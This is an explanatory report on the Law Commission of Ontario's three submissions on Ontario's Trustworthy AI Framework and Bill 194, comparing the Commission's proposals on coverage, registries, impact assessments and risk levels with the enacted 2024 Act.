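# The Law Commission of Ontario's submissions on the Trustworthy AI Framework and Bill 194

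## The Law Commission, Ontario's AI framework and the passage of Bill 194

In November 2024, Ontario's legislature passed Bill 194, a law on how public bodies may use artificial intelligence. The Law Commission of Ontario called it the provincial government's first effort to regulate AI in *LCO Appears Before Bill 194 Standing Committee* (2024). Public bodies were already trying the technology. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the independent officer who oversees the province's access and privacy laws, listed some of the uses in *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A Toronto hospital was predicting daily emergency department visits, software was monitoring students for signs of cheating in remote university exams, and police services were exploring facial recognition.

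The bill's full title is the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024. Its first schedule enacts a separate statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 ("the 2024 Act"), which deals with cyber security, AI and children's digital information. A second schedule amends Ontario's main freedom of information and privacy statute. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) advised the government three times on rules for public-sector AI, once before the bill was introduced and twice while it was before the legislature. On the bill, it commented only on the AI provisions, sections 5 to 8 of the 2024 Act.

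### The Law Commission and its earlier reports

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is a law reform body at Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University in Toronto. It was founded in 2008 and has a small staff under a board of governors, according to its page *The People Behind the LCO*. The Law Foundation of Ontario, the Law Society of Ontario (which regulates the province's lawyers) and the law school fund it, according to the LCO's *How We Make Change Happen*. The law school and York University also provide in-kind support.

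No ministry is on that list of funders, but the Ministry of the Attorney General appoints a member of the LCO's board. The *LCO Good Governance Policy* lets each founding partner appoint a member, and the ministry is one of those partners. The LCO has said that it considers government interest when choosing projects, but may still take up a subject in which the government shows none.

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) writes reports and makes submissions, but they bind no one. A minister can adopt all, some or none of its advice. *Accountable AI* (2022) credits the LCO's past reports with changes to legislation and policy, and notes that judges often cite them. The way to judge the LCO's influence on Bill 194 is to compare the wording it wanted with the wording the legislature passed.

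Much of the argument in its AI submissions comes from three reports. The earliest, *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in the American Justice System* (October 2020), is a study of the scoring tools that American criminal courts use when they decide whether to hold an accused person before trial. Its argument, in the summary on the Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Purpose* page, is that Canadian policymakers should work through the legal and policy problems of such tools before the tools come into wide use. (The LCO's own pages give the title in more than one form; "in American Criminal Justice" is the same report.)

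Six months later, Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay (2021), in *Regulating AI*, argued that ethical guidelines are too vague and too reliant on voluntary compliance to prevent harm, so governments need legislation as a base, supplemented by guidelines and best practices. They called this combination of binding and non-binding rules a "mixed model". In *Accountable AI*, published in June 2022, the LCO argued that regulation alone would not make government AI legally accountable, and that people also need a realistic chance to challenge a decision and get a remedy, which requires reforms to human rights law, administrative law and access to the courts. That report appeared a year after the first submission, so only the two 2024 submissions draw on it. The November 2024 submission also included an excerpt from a then unfinished study of AI in criminal justice, and the Law Commission of Ontario's *Independent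 and Authoritative Advice on Law Reform* page now announces that project's final report.

### The Trustworthy AI Framework

While the LCO was writing these reports, the province was developing its own policy. It consulted on a digital and data strategy in 2019 and published draft "Alpha" principles on ethical and transparent AI in 2020. From 7 May to 4 June 2021, it asked the public what a "Trustworthy AI Framework" should contain. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021) page listed three draft commitments: "no AI in secret", uses of AI that people in Ontario can trust, and AI that benefits everyone in the province.

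The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recorded three draft commitments. Under the first, people would know when, why and how the government used algorithms, and what their rights were if harm occurred. Under the second, there would be rules and tools, matched to the level of risk, for applying algorithms safely in government programs. The third was less specific, and envisaged economic and social benefits for Ontarians from AI rooted in individual rights and reflecting the province's diverse communities.

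Respondents to the government's survey wanted more than transparency. Under the first commitment, they ranked highest a proposal to give people rights against biased systems, such as a right to contest a result or to opt out. Others asked for a list of the AI tools the government uses. The Government of Ontario opened its summary of feedback on secrecy with a four-sentence passage on "black box" systems and the need for disclosure. The passage matches the LCO's 2021 submission almost word for word, apart from a parenthesis explaining the term, but the government did not name the author.

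In September 2021 the province announced an action plan to put the Alpha documents into practice and improve its inventory of AI and algorithms. In January 2022 it released a revised set of six "Beta Principles". "Beta" is a software term for a test version that may still change. Under the principles, AI in government should be safe, "good and fair", "transparent and explainable", "human centric", "sensible and appropriate", and "accountable and responsible".

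The text under these headings is more demanding than they suggest. For example, when automation makes or assists a decision, a person who asks should get a meaningful explanation of the decision, how it was made and its consequences.

The wording of the three commitments also changed. In 2021 the government had mentioned ways to challenge a decision only in its supporting notes. By 2024 they were part of the third commitment itself. The version that the LCO quoted to the government "guarantees that the right processes will be in place to challenge decisions" made with AI, so the LCO could compare the bill with that promise.

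None of this was law, however. A person who received an unexplained decision could point to the Beta Principles but had no evident way to enforce them. The Law Commission of Ontario praised the framework in 2022 but said that its legal status, scope, transparency and enforceability all needed more work. Even the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019 and mandatory for most federal departments, has the same enforcement problem. Its obligations and penalties are internal to government. Thomas and colleagues quoted the law professor Teresa Scassa's observation that "directives do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations".

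### Statutes, regulations and the word "prescribed"

Bill 194 was meant to turn at least part of this policy into law. How much of it depends on the difference between a statute and a regulation. A statute is a law that the legislature passes after a public debate and vote. A regulation is a rule that cabinet or a single minister makes under a power in a statute. It is just as binding as a statute, but the legislature does not vote on it. Ontario's statutes refer to cabinet as "the Lieutenant Governor in Council", meaning the Crown's representative acting on cabinet's advice.

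The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), the official text of the bill as amended in committee, defines "prescribed" as prescribed by the regulations made under the Act. Wherever the word appears, the reader has to look for the details in those regulations, which may not exist yet.

Under section 5(2), a public body "shall" provide information to the public about its use of AI. Despite this mandatory wording, it takes several steps to determine whether a ministry that wants to use an AI system to sort benefit applications must publish anything.

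1. Has a regulation named this ministry? Section 5(1) applies only to "such public sector entities as may be prescribed".
2. Has a regulation described this kind of use? The section covers AI only "in prescribed circumstances".
3. What must the ministry publish, where and when? Section 5(2) leaves that to the regulations too, and section 7 lets cabinet exempt bodies from the requirement in specified circumstances.

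If the answer at the first or second step is no, the duty does not apply to the ministry. The duties in the next two subsections, to develop an accountability framework and to manage risks, depend on the same two conditions. Cabinet is not obliged to make the regulations that would meet those conditions, since section 7 provides only that it "may" make regulations and sets no deadline. The 2024 Act also takes effect only on a day that the government names by proclamation, so royal assent, the formal last step in passing a bill, did not by itself bring the AI provisions into force.

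Legislatures often leave detail to regulations, and there are decent reasons for doing so. Charles Finlay, who directs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, told the committee hearing of 15 November 2024 that it was better in this case to leave many details to regulation because the threats change so quickly (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). He was talking about the cyber security sections, but his point applies to AI to some extent, because a technical standard fixed in a statute in 2024 could be out of date before the legislature amended it. George Comrie of Engineers for the Profession, an advocacy group, was less comfortable with this approach. He supported making public agencies accountable, but warned the same committee that the difficulties would lie in details nobody had drafted yet, and he doubted that even regulations could keep up with AI.

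The LCO made two objections in its June 2024 submission. First, if a statute does not require the regulations to deal with a subject, there is no assurance that they will. Second, if most of the important decisions are made in regulations, Ontarians may have no chance to review them or take part in making them. The second objection is a little weaker, because a government can consult on draft regulations. But that consultation is optional, whereas a bill goes through public debate as a matter of course.

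The LCO's mixed model has a place for regulations, and its own draft amendments left matters such as the definition of risk categories to cabinet. The disagreement was over which matters are too basic to leave to cabinet. Susie Lindsay, the LCO's counsel, told the committee that AI principles are fairly well aligned around the world and that people differ mainly on how to put them into practice. If she is right, the principles are stable enough for a statute, and Finlay's worry about speed applies mostly to the details.

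### Three submissions and a short timetable

The three submissions differ in form, partly because the LCO was responding to something different each time. The LCO's *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (June 2021) responded to the public consultation. There was no framework to criticise yet, only the three draft commitments, and the government was asking for "big picture" ideas, which the LCO thought was the right way to begin. Of the submission's ten recommendations, six were promises for the province to make publicly and four were first steps toward keeping them. The submission also attached a list of high-risk uses from the European Commission's proposed AI rules.

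Unlike the first submission, the second responded to the text of a bill, and its tone is sharper. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), dated 11 June 2024, made eleven recommendations on the bill as the government had introduced it four weeks earlier. The LCO called the AI sections, at about a page and a half, too brief, and measured them against the province's own framework and Beta Principles as well as foreign laws. It mostly described the changes it wanted without drafting the wording, though it proposed a new sentence for the preamble.

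The Law Commission of Ontario's third submission, also titled *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), went to the legislature's Standing Committee on Justice Policy on 15 November 2024. It merged the first two recommendations from June into one, which brought the total to ten. This time the Commission also supplied statutory wording for the first seven. Lindsay described the remaining three to the committee as promises that the province could make to the people of Ontario. Of the three submissions, this one allows the closest clause-by-clause comparison with the 2024 Act.

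It also came very late. Todd McCarthy, the minister of public and business service delivery, had introduced the bill on 13 May 2024. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's record shows that members debated it on 28 May at second reading, the stage at which they decide whether to support a bill in principle, and not again until 22 October. A week later, on 29 October, the House limited the time for debate, approved the bill in principle and sent it to the committee, which held public hearings on 14 and 15 November.

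Lindsay and Nye Thomas, the LCO's executive director, appeared on the second of those days. They had seven minutes to speak, followed by 39 minutes of questions shared with Finlay and the engineers' group. Thomas argued that regulating public-sector AI was no longer new, because other jurisdictions had been doing it by trial and error for years. He said Bill 194 covered many of the right subjects but was incomplete.

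The hearing took place on a Friday, and amendments were due by 5 p.m. the following Tuesday, 19 November. The LCO could not file amendments itself, and any member who wanted to use its wording had a weekend and two working days to do so. The committee went through the bill clause by clause on 21 November. On Monday, 25 November, it reported the amended bill to the House, which adopted the report, held the third-reading debate and passed the bill the same day. The bill received royal assent at 4:32 that afternoon (Ontario Gazette, 2024).

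The LCO's drafted amendments came only ten days before enactment. This left the committee little time to weigh new statutory language, which may explain some of what happened to the LCO's wording. It cannot explain all of it, because the government had had the substance of nearly every amendment since June and several of the ideas since 2021.

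## What the law is for and whom it covers

The LCO argued in all three submissions that rules on public-sector AI belong in a statute, an idea the government had heard since 2021. Its requests on the law's purposes and coverage rest on the same argument, because cabinet decides whatever the statute leaves open.

### Statute or regulation

When Ontario consulted in 2021, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) asked the government to build the framework on the LCO's mixed model, with legislation as the base. Legislation would give every department and agency within its scope the same direction, and the government could not change the framework without going back to the legislature and the public. The LCO also doubted that lawsuits, best practices or piecemeal laws could deal with the risks of AI. It listed the subjects a statute should cover, from a definition of AI to procurement, remedies and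 independent oversight.

The 2024 Act defines AI and lets cabinet ban particular uses, a power that was on the Law Commission of Ontario's (LCO's) list. But it has no provisions on procurement, remedies or independent oversight of AI. The LCO doubted that regulations would fill such gaps. It also argued, in *Bill 194 Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector* (June 2024), that the government could not rely on other laws to fill them, because the LCO's own research had found gaps in those laws too.

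Government members thought the province should legislate first and add the rules later. Stéphane Sarrazin had discussed AI with European parliamentarians and noticed that "everybody wants to wait until they have the right legislation", according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript of 15 November. Aris Babikian thought regulations were the best place for the witnesses' suggestions because nobody could foresee every development.

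Nye Thomas agreed with Sarrazin that law reform has to learn from experience, but said the bill "just isn't quite at the starting line yet". He said the European Union's AI Act was 140 pages long, and that he would not support a law of that length either.

Thomas had a better answer to the worry about speed. He argued that rules on AI need not describe any technology. A government sets common rules for spending public money and holds an agency accountable if it breaks them, without examining every dollar the agency spends. He thought duties to disclose and explain AI systems could work the same way. Such duties would not go out of date with the next generation of software. Comrie, the engineers' representative, similarly favoured putting principles in the statute and the next level of detail in regulations, and leaving the rest to competent professionals.

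Amendment 4, proposed by Chris Glover of the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP), would have kept the detail in regulations but given the public a say in them. Nobody could have made a regulation under the Act until the minister had published a draft, considered public comments and reported to cabinet on them. Whoever made the regulation would also have had to consult the Privacy Commissioner. The amendment would also have required the minister to develop a governance framework for AI.

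Brian Riddell, for the government, replied that the amendment largely duplicated existing frameworks and would reduce flexibility. The committee defeated it by six votes to one, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript of 21 November. Riddell's objection about flexibility was reasonable, because the amendment made no exception for urgent regulations. But his objection about duplication concerned the governance framework, and he did not identify any law that already required public comment on these regulations.

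The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, also presents the case for the government's approach. It describes enabling legislation, a statute that mainly grants powers to make rules, as a durable foundation whose requirements the government can refine as technologies change. But the entry makes the expected benefits conditional on regulations being approved, and in September 2026, almost two years after the bill passed, there were still no AI regulations.

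### Human rights in the preamble

A preamble is the opening statement of a statute's aims. It imposes no duties, but as Lindsay told the committee, it is "an interpretive guide". Such guidance matters more in a law that leaves most of its content to later regulations.

In the preamble to Bill 194, the government said it believes public-sector AI should be used in a "responsible, transparent, accountable and secure manner", to the benefit of Ontarians, "while protecting privacy". In its June wording, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) kept the sentence and added human rights and procedural fairness after privacy. In its November wording, in *Bill 194 Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector* (2024), the LCO changed "should" to "must", added "trustworthy" to the adjectives, and called for "managing risks" as well as respecting privacy, human rights and procedural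 fairness.

The legislature enacted the government's sentence unchanged, so the official text of Bill 194 mentions only privacy. That sentence is easy to miss because it is in the preamble to Bill 194 as a whole, and the separate consolidated text, the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024), begins with definitions and contains no statement of purpose.

The LCO wanted human rights in the preamble partly because AI systems can discriminate. Records of arrests, child welfare cases or suspected fraud may reflect biased practices, and a system trained on them can repeat the bias. A system's design can also cause discrimination, for example when software mistakes a disability for cheating. The LCO argued that the province had already accepted procedural fairness by promising meaningful explanations and a way to challenge AI decisions.

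The government answered that the Human Rights Code, Ontario's anti-discrimination statute, already applied. Brian Saunderson, a government member, told the committee that all provincial legislation must comply with the Code and that section 14 of the bill "specifically states that". Section 14 provides that other Acts prevail over this one in a conflict. This protects the Code in the same way as any other statute, but the section does not mention the Code.

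The Code's primacy was not really in dispute. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*, a submission to the minister, began by affirming that the Code has primacy over all other provincial Acts, but still recommended adding human rights to the preamble. Lindsay explained that primacy might not be enough because people use human rights law after something has gone wrong, and governments elsewhere had deployed discriminatory systems despite having similar laws.

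The Ontario Human Rights Commission gave figures for two of her examples, Denmark and the Netherlands. A Danish system for detecting welfare fraud led to about 50,000 investigations, of which only eight percent ended in some form of punishment. The Dutch tax authority wrongly investigated 20,000 families over child benefits after an algorithm singled out people for their ethnicity or dual nationality, and about half of those families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. These cases show that a government can deploy a bad system despite a general ban on discrimination, but not that a preamble would have prevented it. The LCO's proposals for assessing systems before use were probably a better safeguard than its proposed preamble.

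The claim that a reference to human rights was redundant is hard to reconcile with the preamble, which mentions privacy even though Ontario already had privacy laws for public bodies. The Human Rights Commission also pointed out that a 2019 policing statute listed the importance of safeguarding Charter and Code rights among its principles, although those rights already applied to the police.

Glover argued instead that the government had already passed laws overriding Charter rights and the Code, so this bill needed to include human rights protections. Saunderson replied that the legislature would still have the same power to override them. He was right on this point, because a future legislature could override a preamble too.

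The two men also disagreed about what Charles Finlay, the cyber security expert, had told them. Saunderson said Finlay had opposed putting human rights principles in the statute, while Glover said Finlay had agreed to it. The hearing transcript partly supports both. Finlay answered "potentially, yes" for the AI provisions when asked whether the legislation should contain a set of principles that included human rights. He later called the Charter, the Code and other statutes "a sufficient guardrail".

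The committee never voted on adding human rights to the preamble. When Glover moved amendment 32, which referred to both privacy and human rights, the chair, Lorne Coe, ruled it out of order. He explained that after second reading, a committee can make a substantive change to a preamble only if amendments to the bill make that change necessary. The committee then approved the existing preamble on a show of hands.

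Under that rule, the committee could not have adopted the LCO's new preamble without first changing the body of the bill. The closest attempt at such a change, amendment 4, had failed that morning. It would have required a governance framework to ensure that AI systems respected human rights. Neither amendment 4 nor amendment 32 mentioned procedural fairness. Amendment 32 also went well beyond the LCO's request, since it would have replaced the whole preamble, removing the passages on cyber security and children.

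### Which bodies and systems the Act can reach

In 2021 the LCO wanted a single framework for all governments, agencies, courts and tribunals under provincial jurisdiction. The federal Directive did not apply to them, and experience elsewhere suggested that municipalities, police services and child welfare agencies had deployed some of the riskiest systems.

The 2024 Act can apply to many of these bodies. Its definition of "public sector entity" includes children's aid societies, school boards and the institutions covered by Ontario's two freedom of information statutes. The *Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (1990) covers ministries, hospitals and any other body designated in its regulations. The *Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (1990) covers municipalities and many local boards, including school boards. The definition therefore adds only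 children's aid societies to the bodies those statutes cover, and by including them the bill met part of the LCO's request.

A body that fits the definition has no AI duties until it meets both conditions in section 5(1), which require that the body be prescribed and that it use AI in prescribed circumstances. Cabinet could, for instance, name hospitals and leave out school boards, or cover hospitals only when they use AI to decide which patients to treat first. Section 6, on disclosure and human oversight of particular uses, has its own list of prescribed entities, so a body could fall under one section but not the other.

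The LCO's November redraft removed both conditions, so section 5 would have applied to "all public sector entities" that use or intend to use an AI system. This would have closed the gap but burdened small bodies. Comrie, who was also the mayor of a small municipality, told the committee that many public agencies lacked the money and staff for what the bill might ask of them. He was answering a question about cyber security, but a small town would need staff for AI duties too. To limit this burden, the LCO proposed keeping the basic duties light and adding more as the risk increased.

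The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs, and cabinet can add other systems by regulation. In 2021 the LCO asked for rules on both AI and automated decision-making, a wider category. Glover's main example of harm is an Australian welfare program that wrongly flagged 381,000 people after comparing annual tax records with reported income. A program that does only this kind of arithmetic arguably infers nothing, so it might fall outside the Act unless cabinet added it.

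It is also unclear whether the 2024 Act covers contractors that run their own AI systems on a public body's behalf. The Logic's *To set rules for AI in government, Ontario has to decide what government means* described a federal dispute over recruiters who used AI tools while working for the Department of National Defence. The former official who wrote the federal Directive thought it covered them, and the department disagreed. Under section 1(2) of the Ontario Act, a public body is using AI even if the system is publicly available or a third party developed it, but the subsection does not mention contractors running their own systems. The next subsection, on digital information, expressly includes what third parties do on a public body's behalf, so a court might take the difference to be deliberate.

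### Police, courts and tribunals

The LCO's most serious complaint about coverage concerned criminal justice. Thomas told the committee that facial recognition, predictive policing and algorithms for bail and sentencing are the highest-risk public uses of AI, because they are the most intrusive and affect liberty, due process and equality. Governments in the United States had introduced such tools before passing comprehensive legislation, and the LCO described an "extraordinary backlash" there.

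The Human Rights Commission explained that predictive policing software forecasts crime from past crime data, which partly reflects where the police have looked. If officers follow its forecasts, neighbourhoods that they already over-police receive still more attention. The Commission reported that some police services had begun to use such techniques, and that American departments had cancelled contracts because of flawed methods and unreliable results.

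Some Canadian police services had already used Clearview AI's facial recognition tool, which compares a suspect's face with images from the internet. Thomas said that the privacy commissioner had found this kind of mass collection of images inappropriate, and that the LCO supported limits on police use of facial recognition. For bail and sentencing algorithms, the LCO relied mainly on American experience. The LCO also wanted Ontario to go further than the federal Directive, its main Canadian model, because the Directive leaves out criminal justice. The European Union, by contrast, presumes that many law enforcement tools are high-risk.

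In both 2024 submissions, the LCO stated that neither of Ontario's freedom of information Acts includes police services, courts or tribunals in its definition of an institution, and that Bill 194 therefore could not apply to them. It proposed adding all three by name. The statement about the definitions is right about courts, wrong about municipal police boards and too broad about tribunals.

The municipal Act lists a "police service board", the civilian body that oversees a local force, among its institutions. The province's *Directory of Institutions* includes police services among the organisations that the municipal Act covers. The Privacy Commissioner's office has applied that Act to police records for decades. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order MO-1288* (2000), for example, the Toronto Police Services Board was the institution that had to answer a request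 for records of complaints against officers. Since the 2024 Act adopts the municipal Act's definition of an institution, cabinet can prescribe these boards.

The provincial Act covers ministries, so it covers the Ontario Provincial Police, which is part of a ministry, and Crown prosecutors, who work for the Ministry of the Attorney General. The Act does not name tribunals, but it covers any "agency, board, commission, corporation or other body" that its regulations designate. A tribunal is therefore a public sector entity under the 2024 Act only if those regulations designate it.

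| Body | Can cabinet prescribe it under section 5? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries, including the provincial police and Crown prosecutors | Yes | The provincial Act covers ministries |
| Hospitals | Yes | The provincial Act names them |
| Municipalities, school boards and library boards | Yes | The municipal Act names them |
| Municipal police boards | Yes | The municipal Act names them |
| Children's aid societies | Yes | The 2024 Act names them |
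| Tribunals | Some | It depends on designation under the provincial Act |
| Courts | No | Neither freedom of information Act names them |
| Legislative Assembly | No | The 2024 Act excludes it |

The LCO's practical warning still holds after this correction. A police service could adopt predictive policing without any duty under section 5, because cabinet has not prescribed its board. But the remedy is simpler than the LCO suggested, since cabinet could extend the 2024 Act to municipal police boards by regulation. No regulation under the Act could extend it to the courts. If prosecutors used an algorithm to decide whether to oppose bail, the Act could apply to their ministry, but it could not apply to a court that adopted the same tool for its judges. The Human Rights Commission described the policing problem more accurately when it said policing was "missing from the legislation's specified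 areas of focus".

### The exclusion of the Legislative Assembly

No committee member moved the LCO's redraft of the definition or of section 5(1). The committee's only change to the definition narrowed it. Riddell moved a government amendment to add the words "other than the assembly", which removed the legislature itself from the law. He declined when the chair asked whether he wanted to explain it. Glover asked legislative counsel what the words meant, then argued that members of the legislature should follow the same rules as the rest of the public sector.

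Saunderson then gave two reasons for the exclusion. The first, consistency with the municipal freedom of information Act, is puzzling because the amendment changed the part of the definition that refers to the provincial Act, and the Assembly is the first institution on that Act's list. His second reason, the separation of powers, was stronger. Without the exclusion, cabinet could have made regulations on how the legislature uses AI, although the legislature is supposed to hold cabinet to account. The amendment passed by six votes to one.

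The definition has not changed since. The province's internal policy, the Responsible Use of AI Directive, currently covers only ministries and provincial agencies, according to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*. The directive does not cover municipalities, police boards, hospitals, school boards or children's aid societies. The government's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* says the province is still considering requirements for the broader public sector.

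## Disclosure, impact assessments, risk levels and banned uses

A public body that meets the conditions in section 5(1) has the duties in the rest of section 5, and section 6 can add others. The Law Commission of Ontario's November submission, *Bill 194* (2024), proposed replacement wording for sections 5(2), 5(3) and 5(4). No committee member moved that wording, and the committee left sections 5 and 6 unchanged.

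| Duty | LCO's request in 2021 | LCO's position in November 2024 | Enacted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, s. 5(2) | Mandatory public AI registers | Post details on a provincial registry and notify people subject to a decision | "provide information to the public about their use" of AI |
| Accountability, s. 5(3) | Mandatory, published impact assessments | Implement a "provincially developed and mandated" framework that includes an impact assessment | "develop and implement an accountability framework" |
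| Risk, s. 5(4) | Regulation based on risk, with measures against bias | Risk categories "shall be prescribed", with safeguards to match | "take such steps as may be prescribed to manage risks" |
| Other requirements, s. 5(5) | No separate request | No new wording | Use AI "in accordance with any prescribed requirements" |
| Bans, s. 5(6) | Power to ban technologies, and no high-risk systems in the meantime | No new wording, but regulations must set criteria for bans | No use that "is prohibited by the regulations" |
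| Human oversight, s. 6 | No separate request | No new wording | An individual "exercises oversight" of the use |

Like the Government of Ontario's consolidated text, the LCO's draft left detail to regulations, but it fixed the subjects that they had to cover.

### Registries and notice to the person affected

An AI registry is a public website that lists the AI systems government bodies use. In 2021 the Law Commission of Ontario called for a registry covering every AI system in Ontario's public sector. It argued that disclosure helps people find discriminatory results, software errors and bad data. Disclosure is also part of procedural fairness, the duty of a public decision-maker to give the person affected notice, a hearing, an unbiased decision and reasons.

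The November draft had two tiers of disclosure. A public body would have listed every AI system on the provincial registry and notified anyone subject to a decision the system made or aided. For riskier systems, it would also have published, in plain language, how the components work, how the system supports the decision, what any audits found, what data the system was trained on, and the impact assessment.

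The notice had to mention the person's "right to contest", but the draft did not create that right. People could have contested a decision only where another law already allowed it, for example through an appeal to a tribunal.

The Law Commission of Ontario's June submission, *Bill 194* (2024), had gone further, recommending that people also have a right, "in appropriate circumstances", to opt for a human decision. In November, the LCO mentioned this right only in the explanatory text, as a possibility. It did not explain why it had left the right out of the draft clause, although respondents to the government's 2021 survey had favoured such rights.

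Section 6 comes closest to a duty to inform the person affected. It requires a prescribed body to "disclose information" about its use of AI, without specifying to whom, and requires an individual to oversee the use and provide additional information. Under section 7, this additional information may include how to make inquiries. Someone who has lost a benefit needs more than that, but the LCO still called the oversight duty "a welcome, but rare, mandatory legislative requirement".

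The committee considered one change to section 5(2), Chris Glover's amendment 10, which would have also required bodies to publish the results of any compliance assessment. According to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript of 21 November, Brian Riddell replied that detailed disclosure could show hackers where a system was vulnerable. Glover answered that he was only asking for people to know when they were dealing with AI.

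Neither argument quite fits the amendment. Riddell had a point, because assessment results can contain sensitive detail, but section 7 already lets cabinet list information that bodies need not provide. The government's clause already provided for public information about AI use, which was all Glover said he wanted. The amendment failed by six votes to one.

### What happened to the province's voluntary list

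The Law Commission of Ontario's (LCO) best evidence for a mandatory registry was the page for AI tools in the province's online data catalogue, which no law required ministries to use. In March 2021 the page listed eight tools, including a COVID-19 self-assessment, a screening questionnaire for courthouse visitors and several tools from the agriculture ministry. The LCO found the same eight tools when it checked again in June 2024.

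An unchanged list does not prove that ministries were leaving systems out, because they may have had nothing to add. The later omission of Microsoft's Copilot Chat is stronger evidence. In July 2024 the province still explained, on the Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, that it listed its tools "to be transparent about how we use AI". In May 2025 the page still listed eight tools, with all six agricultural ones marked as unavailable to the public and under review. It did not list Copilot Chat, although, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), every provincial public servant had had access to it since October 2024.

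In December 2025 the province published a new list, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*. This one is compulsory for ministries, but under the internal Responsible Use of AI Directive rather than the 2024 Act. Each entry has nine fields, including the system's purpose, the data it uses and any point where a human checks its work. None of the fields is for an impact assessment or audit results.

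The list leaves out provincial agencies and the broader public sector, so it does not cover hospitals, cities or school boards. It also leaves out uses that the province considers too sensitive to disclose, such as for security or law enforcement reasons, and systems that follow set rules without learning. The last exclusion would probably have kept most of the original eight tools, such as the fertilizer calculator, off the new list.

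The Government of Ontario updated its data file, *AI use cases in the OPS*, in June 2026. The file is 2.1 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 characters for nine columns, which leaves room for only a handful of systems.

### Impact assessments and the federal model

An impact assessment is a structured questionnaire that a public body uses to find an AI system's risks and choose safeguards. In June 2024 the Law Commission of Ontario said that a useful assessment must test the system against specific criteria, involve a broad team that includes people from the affected community, be mandatory, be open to the public in some form, and be kept up to date. Disclosure matters because a body that rates its own system can avoid stricter rules by understating the risk, deliberately or by accident.

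The LCO's main model was the assessment tool that accompanies the federal Directive. A department that plans to automate a decision answers questions about the project, its likely effects and the proposed safeguards. The tool had about 60 questions in 2021, and the federal Treasury Board added more after a review completed in 2022. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, which determines what the department must do about matters such as peer review, notice and explanation. The department must publish the assessment and, since that review, must do so before the system goes into production.

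At every level, federal departments must give prominent notice in plain language that they are automating a decision, explain the result to the person affected and check the quality of their data. At levels III and IV, they must also publish how the system works, the results of any audits and a description of the training data. The LCO copied these publication duties almost word for word into its draft of section 5(2).

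The LCO's draft of section 5(3) called for an assessment of privacy, human rights and procedural fairness, and a plan for monitoring the system's performance. The public body would also have had to state the system's purpose and the statutory objective it served. A purpose statement is meant to prevent "drift", where a body acquires a system for one job and gradually uses it for others. The 2024 Act has a partial counterpart, because regulations under section 5(5) may limit a system to specified purposes.

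The larger difference is that the LCO's draft would have had the province write one accountability framework for everyone, while the enacted section has each body develop its own. Regulations may prescribe the form and content, but if they prescribe little, a body could set itself undemanding standards. Glover's amendment 11 would have guaranteed at least a complaints process and records of complaints. Riddell called it redundant because the government could deal with both by regulation, and the committee defeated it six votes to one.

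The LCO had also built an assessment tool with the Ontario Human Rights Commission. This tool is a guide to finding and reducing discrimination at each stage of a system's design and use, whereas the federal tool produces a risk level. It suggests fixes for the problems users find, and both public bodies and private companies can use it. The LCO urged the province to adopt the tool as part of Bill 194 but did not name it in the draft clauses. The LCO described the tool as attached to the November submission in Appendix B, but that appendix contains the excerpt on criminal justice.

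### Risk levels and rights

The LCO's draft of section 5(4) required cabinet to set risk categories in regulations so that duties would increase with risk. Cabinet had to take account of human rights, procedural fairness and privacy when setting them. Public bodies could adapt their assessments to their sector but could not create their own risk categories.

The LCO rejected a split between high and low risk, the approach taken in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill that had stalled by late 2024. The federal Directive has four levels, and so does the European Union's AI Act: banned, high risk, limited risk with transparency duties, and minimal risk. The LCO did not argue against the two-level split at length, but its objection follows from its preference for a "sliding scale" of safeguards. With only two levels, a system just below the line is exempt from every duty that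 applies just above it. The LCO also expected some harmful systems to fall outside any definition of high risk, so it wanted basic duties for all systems.

The LCO also had reservations about risk levels, because assessing risk invites officials to weigh a system's benefits against its harms. The LCO considered human rights "paramount to other interests", with rare exceptions, so it did not think they should be traded for efficiency. If a scheduling tool rated low-risk gave people with disabilities worse appointments, the rating would not excuse the discrimination. Canadian law is a little less absolute than the LCO's language. The Charter permits reasonable limits on rights, but the government must justify them, and a risk score does not do that.

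The draft was less clear about who had to do what. The LCO listed independent audits, tests for bias, staff training and public consultation among the risk management requirements. The draft said risks had to be managed "in accordance with the relevant risk category", but also that the requirements "include" everything on the list. On a strict reading, a small town would need an outside audit of a simple chatbot's source code, even though the sliding scale was supposed to prevent that kind of burden.

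The enacted section 5(4) has the opposite weakness. It requires only the steps that cabinet prescribes and does not mention rights, categories or audits.

### Banned uses and existing systems

In 2021 the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) asked the province not to buy, operate or deploy any high-risk AI system until it had a comprehensive framework in law. The LCO based its definition of "high-risk" on the European Commission's proposed AI rules, which listed eight areas, including biometric identification, education, employment, public benefits and policing. The LCO added tools for child welfare, housing and fraud detection.

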